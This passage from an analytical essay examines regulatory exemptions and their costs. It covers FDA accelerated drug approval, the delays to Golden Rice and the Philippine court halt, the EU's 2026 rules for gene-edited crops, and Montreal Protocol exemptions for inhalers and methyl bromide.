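Some activists went further than the companies and argued that patients should not have to join a trial, and perhaps receive a placebo, to get a new drug. Edgar and Rothman saw at the time that if everyone can have a drug before anyone has tested it, it may become impossible to find out whether it works. Gonsalves and Zuckerman (2015), in *Will 20th century patient safeguards be reversed in the 21st century?*, say the activists were remarkably successful but soon learned that speed had drawbacks.

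In 1987 the FDA began to let companies charge for some drugs still in trials, though they could not advertise these drugs or charge more than their costs. For an immediately life-threatening disease, the FDA could refuse to allow treatment only if the evidence showed an unreasonable risk or gave no reasonable basis for thinking the drug might work. The FDA proposed a broader exemption in April 1992 and adopted it that December, according to the National Academies' *Accelerated Approval*. Congress wrote it into law in 2012.

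### How accelerated approval works

The lung cancer drug Zepzelca has been through every stage of the faster approval route. To qualify, a drug must treat a serious condition for which patients have few good options. Zepzelca was for small cell lung cancer that had spread and had grown during or after chemotherapy.

The company then needs evidence on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. For cancer drugs this is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink, because researchers can measure that in months, while proof of longer survival may take years. The surrogate has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but it doesn't have to be proven. The FDA accepted this kind of evidence for Zepzelca in 2020, and doctors could then prescribe it like any other drug.

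In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients live longer or better. If they do, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if they don't, the FDA can withdraw it. Zepzelca's trial failed to show longer survival, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September 2026 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Each approval covers one use of a drug, so Zepzelca stays on the market for another use, as maintenance treatment alongside a second drug.

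### What early access has achieved

Cancer drugs make up most accelerated approvals. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed all 166 cancer indications that the FDA approved this way from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them (61%) to full approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 30 (18%), and 34 (20%) were still pending. The median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

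A drug can gain conversion without anyone showing that it lengthens life, because many confirmatory trials measure another surrogate, such as how long a cancer takes to grow. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials found a significant improvement in survival.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what patients gained from not having to wait. They studied about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, who took cancer drugs after accelerated approval but before the final decision. For each drug, they used survival figures from the trials to model how long patients would have lived with the drug and with standard treatment.

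Early access added about 76,000 years of life between 2012 and 2022. That averages five months per patient, but three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. More than half of the patients took drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

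This is much better evidence of harm from the 1962 rule than anything available in the 1970s, because it comes from identifiable drugs and randomised trials. Without the exemption, many of these patients would have died sooner. The estimate assumes that they would otherwise have waited until the date of conversion. The wait might have been shorter, because a company that couldn't sell its drug early would have had a stronger reason to finish the trial. But some small companies might never have developed their drugs without early sales.

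### Why the promised evidence arrives late

Before approval, a company loses sales for every month its trial runs late. Once the drug is on sale, the company can make money by finishing its confirmatory trial late. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year and has an even chance of failing that trial. Finishing on time carries a 50% risk of losing the next year's sales, so finishing a year late is worth $100 million on average. Passing would add little revenue at first, because the company is already selling the drug.

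Patients' behaviour changes too. Few will accept a 50% chance of a placebo or an older treatment if their own doctor can prescribe the new drug, and a trial that starts after approval may struggle to recruit. Tibau and colleagues compared how long the 102 successful indications took to reach full approval:

| Situation at accelerated approval | Median years to full approval |
|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial under way | 2.8 |
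| Confirmatory trial not started | 5.6 |
| No boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) | 2.9 |
| Boxed warning | 4.6 |
| Intermediate or high benefit in the first trial | 2.4 |
| Low benefit in the first trial | 3.8 |

The weaker and more dangerous drugs took longest, which fits the idea that companies hurry only when they expect good results. But a small benefit also takes a larger and longer trial to detect, so the figures don't prove that companies stalled on purpose.

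The FDA has its own reasons to let deadlines pass. Withdrawing a drug takes it away from patients who may believe it keeps them alive. The victims of slow approval were mostly anonymous, which once protected the FDA from their complaints. Now the patients who would be better off without a useless drug rarely know who they are, so they seldom press the FDA to withdraw it.

In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack a protein called dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal to be likely to help, but in the trials it reached less than 1%. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the drug's maker, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirmatory evidence and still sells the drug. In November 2025 Sarepta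 published confirmatory results for two similar drugs. Patients who took them for 96 weeks were not significantly better at climbing stairs than those on placebo, but the company plans to seek full approval.

Accelerated approval in effect has a review clause but no sunset clause, so if the evidence never arrives, the drug stays on sale until the FDA acts. The 1962 rule makes the company wait when evidence is missing, whereas the exemption lets it sell the drug while patients bear the uncertainty. That is reasonable for three years if the drug is promising and the disease is fatal, but it becomes hard to defend after ten years.

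### The 2022 reform

In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug priced at $56,000 a year, after its advisers had voted against regular approval. Three of the advisers then resigned. The controversy drew attention to existing delays in confirmatory trials. A government inspector found in 2022 that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates.

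Congress changed the law that December. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which deals with the recruitment problem. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug when its maker objects.

Drug makers have contested only three withdrawals. Before the reform, withdrawing Avastin for breast cancer took 11 months, and withdrawing Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, took 30. Under the new procedure, withdrawing the blood-cancer drug Pepaxto took seven months. One case is too few to prove much, but the threat of a quick withdrawal may also persuade other companies not to contest.

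The FDA became stricter before Congress passed the new law. It withdrew six cancer indications between 1999 and 2021 and another 25 by early 2026, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Most companies agreed to withdraw when the FDA asked. The agency could have asked years earlier, so the earlier failures happened at least partly because it didn't use the powers it had.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024; Zepzelca's withdrawal took about six years. If that analysis grouped drugs by approval date, part of the drop only reflects the 2024 cutoff, because a drug approved in 2018 could not have taken nine years to be withdrawn by then.

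Late trials remain common. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation (27%) had passed their deadline, compared with 4 of 78 in China. The American share is slightly lower than the inspector's 34% in 2022, but the inspector counted drugs for all diseases, so the two figures may not be comparable.

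The requirement to start the trial first is hardest on small companies. Fewer than 150 Americans have Barth syndrome, an inherited disease that weakens the heart. The maker of Forzinity, a drug for the disease, had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, but it would receive the voucher only if the drug was approved. The FDA approved Forzinity in September 2025 and let enrolment in the trial begin in early 2026. Some flexibility is sensible for such a rare disease, but the FDA has less control over a trial that starts after the drug is on sale.

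The reform also doesn't cover the safety studies that the FDA orders after regular approvals. In 2021 the agency approved Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although its own experts had objected that the safety data were limited. It ordered a study of 300 patients, but *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the company had enrolled 21 by autumn 2025. Meanwhile the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had probably or possibly caused. Liver damage was one of the side effects that the study was supposed to investigate.

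## Golden Rice and the European Union's rewritten rules for gene-edited crops

Most governments require a regulator to approve genetically modified (GM) crops before anyone may sell the seed, much as the United States does with new drugs. Critics say this requirement has held back Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, and that India has lost more than a million years of healthy life as a result. The Philippines approved the rice in 2021, but a court halted it in 2024. By contrast, the European Union exempted some gene-edited plants from most of its GM rules in June 2026.

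### What Golden Rice is for

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the human body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 researchers produced a prototype of Golden Rice, with two added genes that restart the process in the grain and turn it yellow. They wanted to help people who eat little besides rice and so often lack vitamin A. The deficiency weakens children's resistance to infection and blinds 250,000 to 500,000 of them a year. More than half of those who go blind die within a year of losing their sight.

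Greenpeace objected in 2005 that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of Golden Rice a day. This figure assumed the child got no vitamin A from other food, and it was much closer to correct for the prototype, which had 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, than for later lines, which have up to 35. In a feeding trial in China, 60 grams of the rice gave children about 60% of their recommended daily intake of vitamin A. The journal retracted the study in 2015 because the researchers could not document proper ethical approval and parental consent.

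### The estimate for India

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) calculated what India lost by not having the rice from 2002 to 2012. They measured the loss in disability-adjusted life years, each a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. India loses about 2.3 million of these a year to vitamin A deficiency, including those from some 71,600 child deaths. They used the pessimistic scenario from an earlier study, in which Golden Rice would save about 204,000 life-years annually, or 9% of the total. Over ten years that comes to 2.04 million, or 1.42 million after discounting later years at 3%.

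Many of these life-years represent blindness and illness. If the rice had reduced deaths by the same 9%, it would have prevented about 6,400 a year, or 64,000 over the decade.

Some of the loss also falls in later years. Wesseler and Zilberman compared a programme that started in 2002 with the same programme starting in 2012. Because farmers take up new seed gradually, the later start would still reduce the benefits well after 2012.

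They also tried to put a price on the opposition. A government that expects to learn more about a risk may gain by waiting, so they worked out how large a hidden cost India's government must have feared for waiting to make sense. They valued a life-year at $500, which made the rice worth $2.76 billion. They assumed an even chance that the fear would prove groundless, and a 10% chance each year of finding out:

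$2.76 billion × (0.03 + 0.5 × 0.10) / (0.03 + 0.10) ≈ $1.7 billion

Spread over ten years, that is about $199 million a year. But the calculation is valid only if the government was holding back a finished product. If the rice wasn't ready, its absence is not evidence of what the government feared.

Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* soon used the figure of 1.42 million as an accusation against the rice's opponents. It said the rice had been ready to start saving millions of lives, apart from regulatory approval.

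### Was the rice ready in 2002?

In 2016, the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover blamed Golden Rice's absence mainly on breeding problems. The rice had performed poorly in Philippine test plots, and breeders were struggling to move the new trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. Nobody had yet asked the Philippine regulator to approve it for commercial planting.

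The dates support them. The state-run Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) applied in February 2017 for field trials of the version that the country later approved. Breeders had dropped an earlier version after disappointing yields. Lines richer in beta-carotene did not exist until 2005, so any Golden Rice on sale in 2002 would have been an early version with perhaps a twentieth as much beta-carotene as the best later ones.

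Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that they had taken the 2002 date from the expectations of experienced breeders and genetic engineers, but inventors' forecasts are often too hopeful. Their other argument is better. Regulators separately approve each "event", which is one insertion of the new genes at one place in the plant's DNA. Testing many events at once would have been faster, but regulation made it too expensive. Developers therefore picked one and spent years crossing it into local varieties, and if it grew badly they had to start again. The rules therefore caused some of the breeding trouble that Stone and Glover describe.

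Nobody knows when the rice would have reached Indian farmers under lighter rules. If it would have reached them in 2009, regulation had prevented three years of use by 2012, a loss of about 600,000 life-years before discounting. Regulation caused no loss in that decade if the rice would not have arrived until 2012 or later. The estimate rests on a conservative assumption about how well the rice would work and a very optimistic one about when it would have been ready, and the assumption about timing matters more.

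Supplements, fortified food and better diets can also supply vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that the rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives existed everywhere, but they note that the deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa despite decades of such programmes. They cite a cost of $3 to $19 per life-year saved with Golden Rice, well below that of the alternatives. This is a good reason to want the rice as well as supplements, but it doesn't justify their 2016 claim that misguided regulation had cost "millions of healthy life years and billions of dollars". By their own main figures, ten years' delay cost about $707 million, and the $1.7 billion measures fear, which they inferred from a model.

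### The Philippine permit and the court case

A legal order stopped Golden Rice in the Philippines when it was ready for planting. PhilRice lists food safety clearances from Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States in 2018, and from the Philippines in December 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting. Vitamin A deficiency affects more than 15% of Philippine children under six, and PhilRice estimates that the rice could double the vitamin A intake of children in the poorest 40% of families.

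In October 2022, Greenpeace, MASIPAG (a network of farmers and scientists) and other petitioners asked the Philippine Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy against environmental damage that threatens people in at least two cities or provinces. Their petition covered Golden Rice and Bt eggplant, which contains a bacterial protein that kills a common pest. The court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence.

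On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the planting permit for Golden Rice and told PhilRice to stop all work under it. The judges also halted Bt eggplant and barred every new application to test, grow, eat or import any GM organism until the government improved its monitoring and risk assessment.

The judges acknowledged that a comprehensive literature shows GM foods to be safe. But they weighed it against "independent studies and anecdotes" from the petitioners and concluded that they could not rule out serious and irreversible harm. A doctor who testified for the petitioners had noticed more skin complaints in villages near insect-resistant corn but had not done a full study. This is thin evidence for stopping a different crop, but it was enough because the court, like supporters of the strong precautionary principle, put the burden of proof on those who wanted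 to change the status quo.

Their criticism of the regulators was more convincing. Officials admitted that nobody was checking consumers' health after the rice went on sale, because they considered it equivalent to ordinary rice. They relied on new research and an online complaints page, which farmers without internet access could not use. Shops did not have to label the food. Under rules adopted in 2021, permits for commercial planting never expired, which, together with the lack of active monitoring, left nobody responsible for noticing a mistake.

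The judges invalidated the planting permit on a narrower ground. The rules required an elected local official on the committee that assessed the field trial in Isabela province. One member was an elected village councillor when PhilRice applied, but she had signed as president of a rural club. PhilRice added an official in 2019, two months after receiving the trial permit. The judges held that this was too late, which made the trial permit invalid and the planting permit with it.

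### What proof would end the halt

The halt lasts until the government agencies in the case, including the departments of agriculture, environment and health, give the court "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements". Developers normally have to supply such proof to regulators.

The order requires proof but doesn't specify a test, an acceptable level of risk, or a date for reviewing the halt. The agencies had already assessed and cleared the rice, so they cannot tell what further evidence would satisfy the judges. The order also makes no exemption for supervised planting in areas where many children lack vitamin A.

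The national science academy's agricultural division objected that the ruling "unnecessarily delays" overdue innovations, according to NAST PHL's *766 more national scientists, academicians and top scientists*. Greenpeace (2024) called it "a monumental win for Filipino farmers". Neither statement measures any harm from the halt. Planting was still at an early stage, with a pilot in Antique province in 2023, so few children can have lost a food they were already eating. The loss grows with each season in which the rice would have spread. Because the product existed and had a permit, the charge of harm is easier to support in the Philippines than in India, although far fewer people are affected.

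### The August correction and the Supreme Court

The court corrected one part of its order within four months. The government had argued that the ban on all GM applications would cut off imports of corn and soya for animal feed, which makes up 60% to 70% of the cost of producing pork, poultry and eggs. BusinessWorld's *Court of Appeals narrows scope of GMO ruling after gov't motion* reports that the judges deleted that ban on 15 August 2024 because other applicants had not had a chance to be heard. Teodoro Mendoza, an agronomist and one of the petitioners, welcomed the change and said that otherwise "the livestock industry will die". The halt on Golden Rice and Bt eggplant stayed in place.

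The livestock industry could show an immediate loss, and the government argued on its behalf. Children who might have eaten Golden Rice and patients waiting for an unapproved drug are much harder to identify.

PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling and to suspend it in the meantime. The court was still reviewing the case on 1 December 2025 and the halt remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). No decision has been reported in 2026. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) refers to "Supreme Court rulings" on the two crops, but the orders now in force came from the Court of Appeals. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on Bt eggplant trials in 2015, then set that decision aside the next year because the trials had already finished.

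The narrower order allowed regulators to approve another GM rice for planting in April 2026. PhilRice and the International Rice Research Institute developed it to supply 30% to 50% of the iron and zinc that young children and pregnant or nursing women need. MASIPAG wants the approval suspended, arguing that regulators have not fixed the weaknesses the court found in their rules.

Supporters of GM crops are meanwhile trying to change how judges think about precaution. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event in September and October for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court. ISAAA, which promotes GM crops, organised it with the industry group CropLife Philippines. Judges need to understand the science, but a course run by one side of a continuing dispute is a poor way to teach it.

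### Why Europe took 25 years

The European Union's main law on GM organisms dates from 2001 and covers plants according to how breeders made them. It exempted older methods of mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants, because these methods had a long record of safe use. Gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place, became practical with the CRISPR technique in 2012, but nobody was sure whether the exemption covered it.

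A French farmers' union and several campaign groups went to court over whether the exemption for plants bred by random mutation also covered gene-edited plants, and in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed a full risk assessment and authorisation, even though plants with many random mutations were exempt from both. The campaigners' victory led to the reform by drawing attention to this inconsistency. In 2019 the member states asked the European Commission for a study, and in 2021 the Commission concluded that the law was no longer suitable for some of the new techniques. It proposed a replacement in 2023.

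The European Commission's *New genomic techniques* gives the simplest explanation for the change, which is that the 2001 law came before the techniques. Counting the delay from 2001 therefore overstates it, since a new exemption would have covered hardly anything for the first eleven years. Still, eight years passed between the court's decision and the new regulation. The 2001 law required regular reports on experience with GM organisms, but did not require anyone to reconsider whether the breeding method was still the right thing to regulate. The reform had to wait for a lawsuit, and then for governments and the European Parliament to settle their differences over patents and labels.

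Supporters of the reform cited competitiveness, food security and crops that need less pesticide. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, called the result a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. They blamed the old rules for lost investment and slower plant breeding, but no one claimed a death toll like the one for Golden Rice. England may provide a rough counterfactual, because it passed a lighter law in 2023 and put it into practice in 2025. If English breeders bring out useful crops before 2028 that Europeans could also have developed, the harm from the EU's delay will be easier to estimate.

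### The two categories

The European Parliament approved the regulation on 17 June 2026 without changing the text that member states' governments had agreed (Council of the EU, *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to EU rules on GM organisms in three decades. The regulation covers plants bred by targeted mutagenesis, which edits a plant's own DNA, or by cisgenesis, which adds genes from plants it could naturally cross with. Golden Rice contains genes from maize and a soil bacterium, so it would still fall under the old rules.

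Within that scope, the new law classifies plants mainly by their final genetic make-up. Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the duties:

| | NGT-1 plants | NGT-2 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | A limited number that conventional breeding could also have produced | Extensive or complex |
| Before sale | Verification that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and authorisation |
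| Labels | On seed and other planting material, plus a public database | Full labelling and traceability |
| National opt-out from growing | No | Yes, even after EU authorisation |
| Organic farming | Not allowed, but unavoidable traces don't break the rules | Not allowed |

After verification, an NGT-1 plant counts as a conventional one. A plant that tolerates herbicides or makes its own insecticide can't qualify as NGT-1, however small the genetic change, so the law considers a plant's traits as well as its genetic make-up. Those two traits were the most controversial in earlier GM crops.

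Under the regulation's mandatory sustainability monitoring, the Commission will track these plants' economic, environmental and social effects once they are on the market, according to Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories*. The Philippine judges had criticised their country's regulators for doing too little of this kind of monitoring.

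The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028. The European Commission says gene-edited plants stay under the old rules until then. Brunton (2026) notes in *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* that three of the regulation's articles already apply and that the Commission will use the two years to write the detailed rules.

### Labels, tracing and patents

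Bags of NGT-1 seed will be labelled, but food produced from it will not. Opponents say this takes away consumers' choice. Supporters can answer that a special label on food equivalent to conventional food would suggest a danger for which there is no evidence. In England, a High Court judge has allowed a challenge to the government's decision not to require labels on such food.

The objection about traceability is stronger, because it holds even if consumers don't care how their food was bred. Laboratories may be unable to tell a small edit from a natural mutation, so tracing depends on records, and for NGT-1 plants only the seed must be labelled. If one of these plants caused allergies, investigators would struggle to find out who had eaten it. Organic growers have a related problem, because the organic rules tolerate unavoidable traces but customers who want none won't necessarily accept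 them.

The last dispute was over patents. In 2024 the Parliament voted to ban patents on all plants made with the new techniques, because small breeders feared having to pay large companies for basic traits. Negotiators replaced the ban with a requirement to disclose patents, voluntary promises to license them on fair terms, and a study of their effects. Members of the Parliament tried to restore most of the ban in June 2026 but fell short of the absolute majority they needed.

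The critics have identified a real tension. An NGT-1 plant skips the safety assessment because conventional breeding could have produced it, yet its maker can still patent it as an invention. The two laws have different purposes, since a new way of making something can deserve a patent even if the product is harmless and familiar. But if patents keep smaller breeders out, the exemption will mainly benefit the companies that could already afford the old approval process. The Commission will set up an expert group to monitor this and may propose binding rules if the group finds that patents are blocking access to plants or concentrating the seed market.

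## The ozone treaty's exemptions for inhalers and farm fumigants

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has required regular reviews from the start, whereas the European Union reconsidered its rules on gene-edited crops only after a lawsuit exposed their inconsistency. The treaty's members also agreed on criteria for exemptions before most of the bans took effect. Hardly anyone now blames the treaty for serious harm, although it made asthma inhalers more expensive for Americans.

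Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. They last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Two chemists proposed this mechanism in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers were still arguing about what had caused the hole when governments signed the treaty two years later, so the preamble to the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) refers to "precautionary measures". Man-made chemicals did turn out to be the primary cause, as Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) report in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*.

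### How members revise the limits

The treaty's original text only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But it also required members to reassess the limits at least every four years from 1990, using reports from expert panels on the atmosphere, environmental effects, and technology and costs.

Members can act on these reports without negotiating a new treaty. If the treaty already covers a chemical, they can "adjust" its schedule by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries. The change then binds every member, including those that voted against it. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. Members of the Stockholm Convention also review their exemption for DDT regularly, but they would have to amend that treaty to end the exemption.

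The members of the Montreal Protocol used this power quickly. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996. In 1997 they moved the end date for methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, from 2010 to 2005. *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997) bases that change on the expert assessments.

Developing countries got about ten more years to phase out CFCs and methyl bromide, and a Multilateral Fund to help pay for the switch. The fund is still needed because members are now phasing out later generations of chemicals. The expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. That is 41% to 57% of the panel's estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat, which administers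 the treaty, calls the support "adequate".

### Two tests for an exemption

In 1992 members adopted a test for "essential" uses in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*. In 1997 they adopted a separate test for "critical" uses of methyl bromide in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*.

| | Essential use, such as CFC inhalers | Critical use of methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A national government | A national government, on behalf of its growers and other users |
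| Why the use matters | It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society | Losing it would cause "a significant market disruption" |
| What else the applicant must show | No feasible, acceptable substitute; minimal use and emissions; too little in existing stocks | The same, plus real efforts to develop substitutes and get them approved |
| Who judges | The expert panel advises and the members decide | The applicant judges the market disruption; the panel advises on the rest and the members decide |
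| When permission ends | After the period approved, unless members renew it | After the year approved, unless members renew it |

Both exemptions therefore work like sunset clauses. A government that wants more has to apply again, and the panel must identify which essential uses no longer qualify.

The requirement to use up existing stocks can decide whether an exemption is granted. In 1993 and 1994, governments applied to keep producing halons, which are gases for putting out fires. The panel's experts found that none of the applications showed that existing stocks were too small. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *OEWG 48 2026 Progress Report* (2026), that finding still holds in the near term, but the available halon is estimated to run out in the 2030s. Aircraft still carry halon, so governments may have to apply again.

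Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a country only has to notify the secretariat to use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency. The experts check afterwards whether the use would have passed the normal test.

### American inhalers after 2008

Most asthma inhalers in the 1990s used CFCs to propel the drug into the lungs. Without an exemption, the ozone treaty would have ended rich countries' supply of new CFCs for these inhalers in 1996. The first American inhaler with a substitute gas, hydrofluoroalkane (HFA), came out that same year. It contained albuterol, the standard drug for opening the airways during an attack. *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols* lists a second HFA albuterol inhaler in 2001 and a third in 2004. A ban in 1996 would have left American patients depending on one company's new inhaler, so the exemption very probably prevented serious harm.

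The FDA decided in 2005 that CFC albuterol inhalers would lose their essential status at the end of 2008. Some manufacturers stopped making them before that date. Dooley (2006), in *The Beat*, reported that pharmacies were starting to run short and that the new inhalers could cost up to three times as much. Some companies were reluctant to commit to the new inhalers while the cheaper ones were still on sale, which is an argument for setting a firm end date.

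Patents were the main reason for the higher price. Albuterol was an old drug, and patients could buy generic CFC inhalers. The HFA versions contained the same drug, but patents protected their formulations and devices. When the FDA removed the CFC inhalers, it also removed the generic competition, and it did not approve a generic HFA albuterol inhaler until 2020. *Trends in Inhaler Prescriptions and Associated Cost in the United States* says that spending on inhaler prescriptions "skyrocketed" after the ban.

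The best-known study of the effect on patients is *The Impact of the US Food and Drug Administration Chlorofluorocarbon Ban on Out-of-pocket Costs and Use of Albuterol Inhalers* (2015), by Anupam Jena and colleagues. They used insurance records from 2004 to 2010 to track what privately insured adults and children with asthma paid for albuterol, how much they used it, and how often they needed medical care. Patients' average out-of-pocket cost per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010.

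Most patients switched to the new inhalers. Jena and colleagues estimated that each $10 increase in cost reduced albuterol use by 0.92 percentage points among adults and 0.54 among children. At that rate, the full $11.40 rise would have reduced adult use by about one percentage point. The researchers found no significant change in hospital admissions, emergency visits or outpatient visits for asthma.

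The ban did cost patients money, but this study found no sign that it made insured people seriously ill. The study covered only people with private insurance, which paid part of the bill. People without insurance had to pay the whole price increase and were more likely to go without an inhaler.

The FDA could have avoided some of this cost by waiting for generic HFA inhalers, but that might have meant making CFCs for another decade. Inhalers accounted for a small share of all CFC use, so the damage to the ozone layer would have been small too. Helping uninsured patients pay would also have protected them. The treaty's test doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't specify for whom a substitute must be "economically feasible", and a product can be feasible for its manufacturer but too expensive for a patient.

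### Methyl bromide on American farms

Farmers inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting to kill fungi, worms and weeds. The bromine it releases destroys ozone much as chlorine does. Rich countries had to stop producing and importing it in 2005, apart from exemptions. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives the amounts that the United States requested and that members approved, as percentages of a 1991 baseline of roughly 25,500 tonnes:

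| Year | Requested (share of baseline) | Approved (share of baseline) | Approved (share of request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% | 37% | 95% |
| 2006 | 35% | 32% | 91% |
| 2007 | 29% | 26% | 90% |
| 2008 | 23% | 21% | 91% |
| 2009 | 19.5% | 16.7% | 86% |
| 2010 | 13.4% | 12.7% | 95% |
| 2011 | 9.4% | 8.1% | 86% |
| 2012 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 87% |

Critics considered these exemptions far too large. In 2003 and 2004, the last two years before the ban, the treaty limited new supplies to 30% of the baseline. The exemptions approved for 2005 came to 37%. That figure included some methyl bromide from stocks, so the two are not quite comparable, but American farmers probably noticed little change when the ban began. Over the eight years, the approvals add up to 157.5% of the baseline, or more than a year and a half of use at the 1991 rate.

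The critics blame the wording of the test. An essential use has to be important for health, safety or the functioning of society, whereas a critical use only has to be important to a market, as judged by the government that wants the exemption. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* includes golf courses, tobacco and ginger among the uses that once qualified. Critics also say that some of the experts who assessed the alternatives had ties to the methyl bromide industry, and that the US government was protecting its growers' market share.

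The approval figures partly support them. Members approved between 86% and 95% of what the United States requested each year, so most of the decline came from smaller American requests rather than refusals. The panel may have been too lenient, or the United States may have asked only for what it expected to get.

A fumigant that works in one soil may fail in another, so growers had reason to ask for exemptions crop by crop. Some approvals were for very small amounts of methyl bromide. In December 2005, treaty members allowed Australia 5.13 tonnes for packaged rice and the Netherlands 120 kilograms in all, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions*. Applicants also had to keep looking for alternatives, and as they found them, whole industries stopped receiving exemptions. By 2016, the last year of American critical-use exemptions, only California strawberry growers and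 producers of dry-cured pork still had them, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*.

The methyl bromide exemption lasted eleven years after the ban took effect, which is a long time, and the procedure was slow. Each round took up to three years from a grower's application to EPA's final rule, so a grower might receive methyl bromide based on tests that newer alternatives had already made outdated. But the annual expiry did eventually end the exemption. Because permission lapsed automatically, EPA never had to take it away from a strawberry grower, the way the FDA has to withdraw a drug's approval.

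Another exemption, which has no end date, lets exporters and port authorities use as much methyl bromide as they need to kill pests in goods before shipment or in quarantine. North Carolina DEQ, the state's environmental agency, puts American crop use in 2013 at about 7.5 million pounds (3,400 tonnes), down from 60 million pounds in 1998. The United States had requested a critical-use exemption of only about 640 tonnes for 2013. Old stocks and the quarantine exemption probably account for much of the difference.

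### Substitutes and the companies that made them

CFCs were unusually easy to replace. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of it. These companies could make the substitutes too, and could sell them at a higher price once the treaty stopped everyone from selling CFCs. The biggest producers gained most from the change. Few of their customers minded which gas was in a refrigerator as long as it kept food cold.

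No single product replaced methyl bromide, and its makers, unlike CFC makers, could not count on selling the substitutes. They and American farm groups opposed the ban. Yet the same treaty covered both chemicals, with the same regular assessments and the same power to adjust the schedule. This suggests that good substitutes and cooperative producers explain more of the treaty's success with CFCs than its reviews and exemptions do. The looser wording of the critical-use test may also have contributed to the trouble over methyl bromide, but that wording was partly a concession to users who had no good alternative.

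Exemptions mattered most where substitutes were late, as with inhalers. These exemptions covered a small share of the chemicals the treaty restricted, but banning those uses could have killed people, and the deaths could have turned the public against the whole treaty.

Many of the substitutes, including the gas in HFA inhalers, are hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Members added these gases to the treaty's list of controlled substances in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment.

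### The ozone layer in 2026

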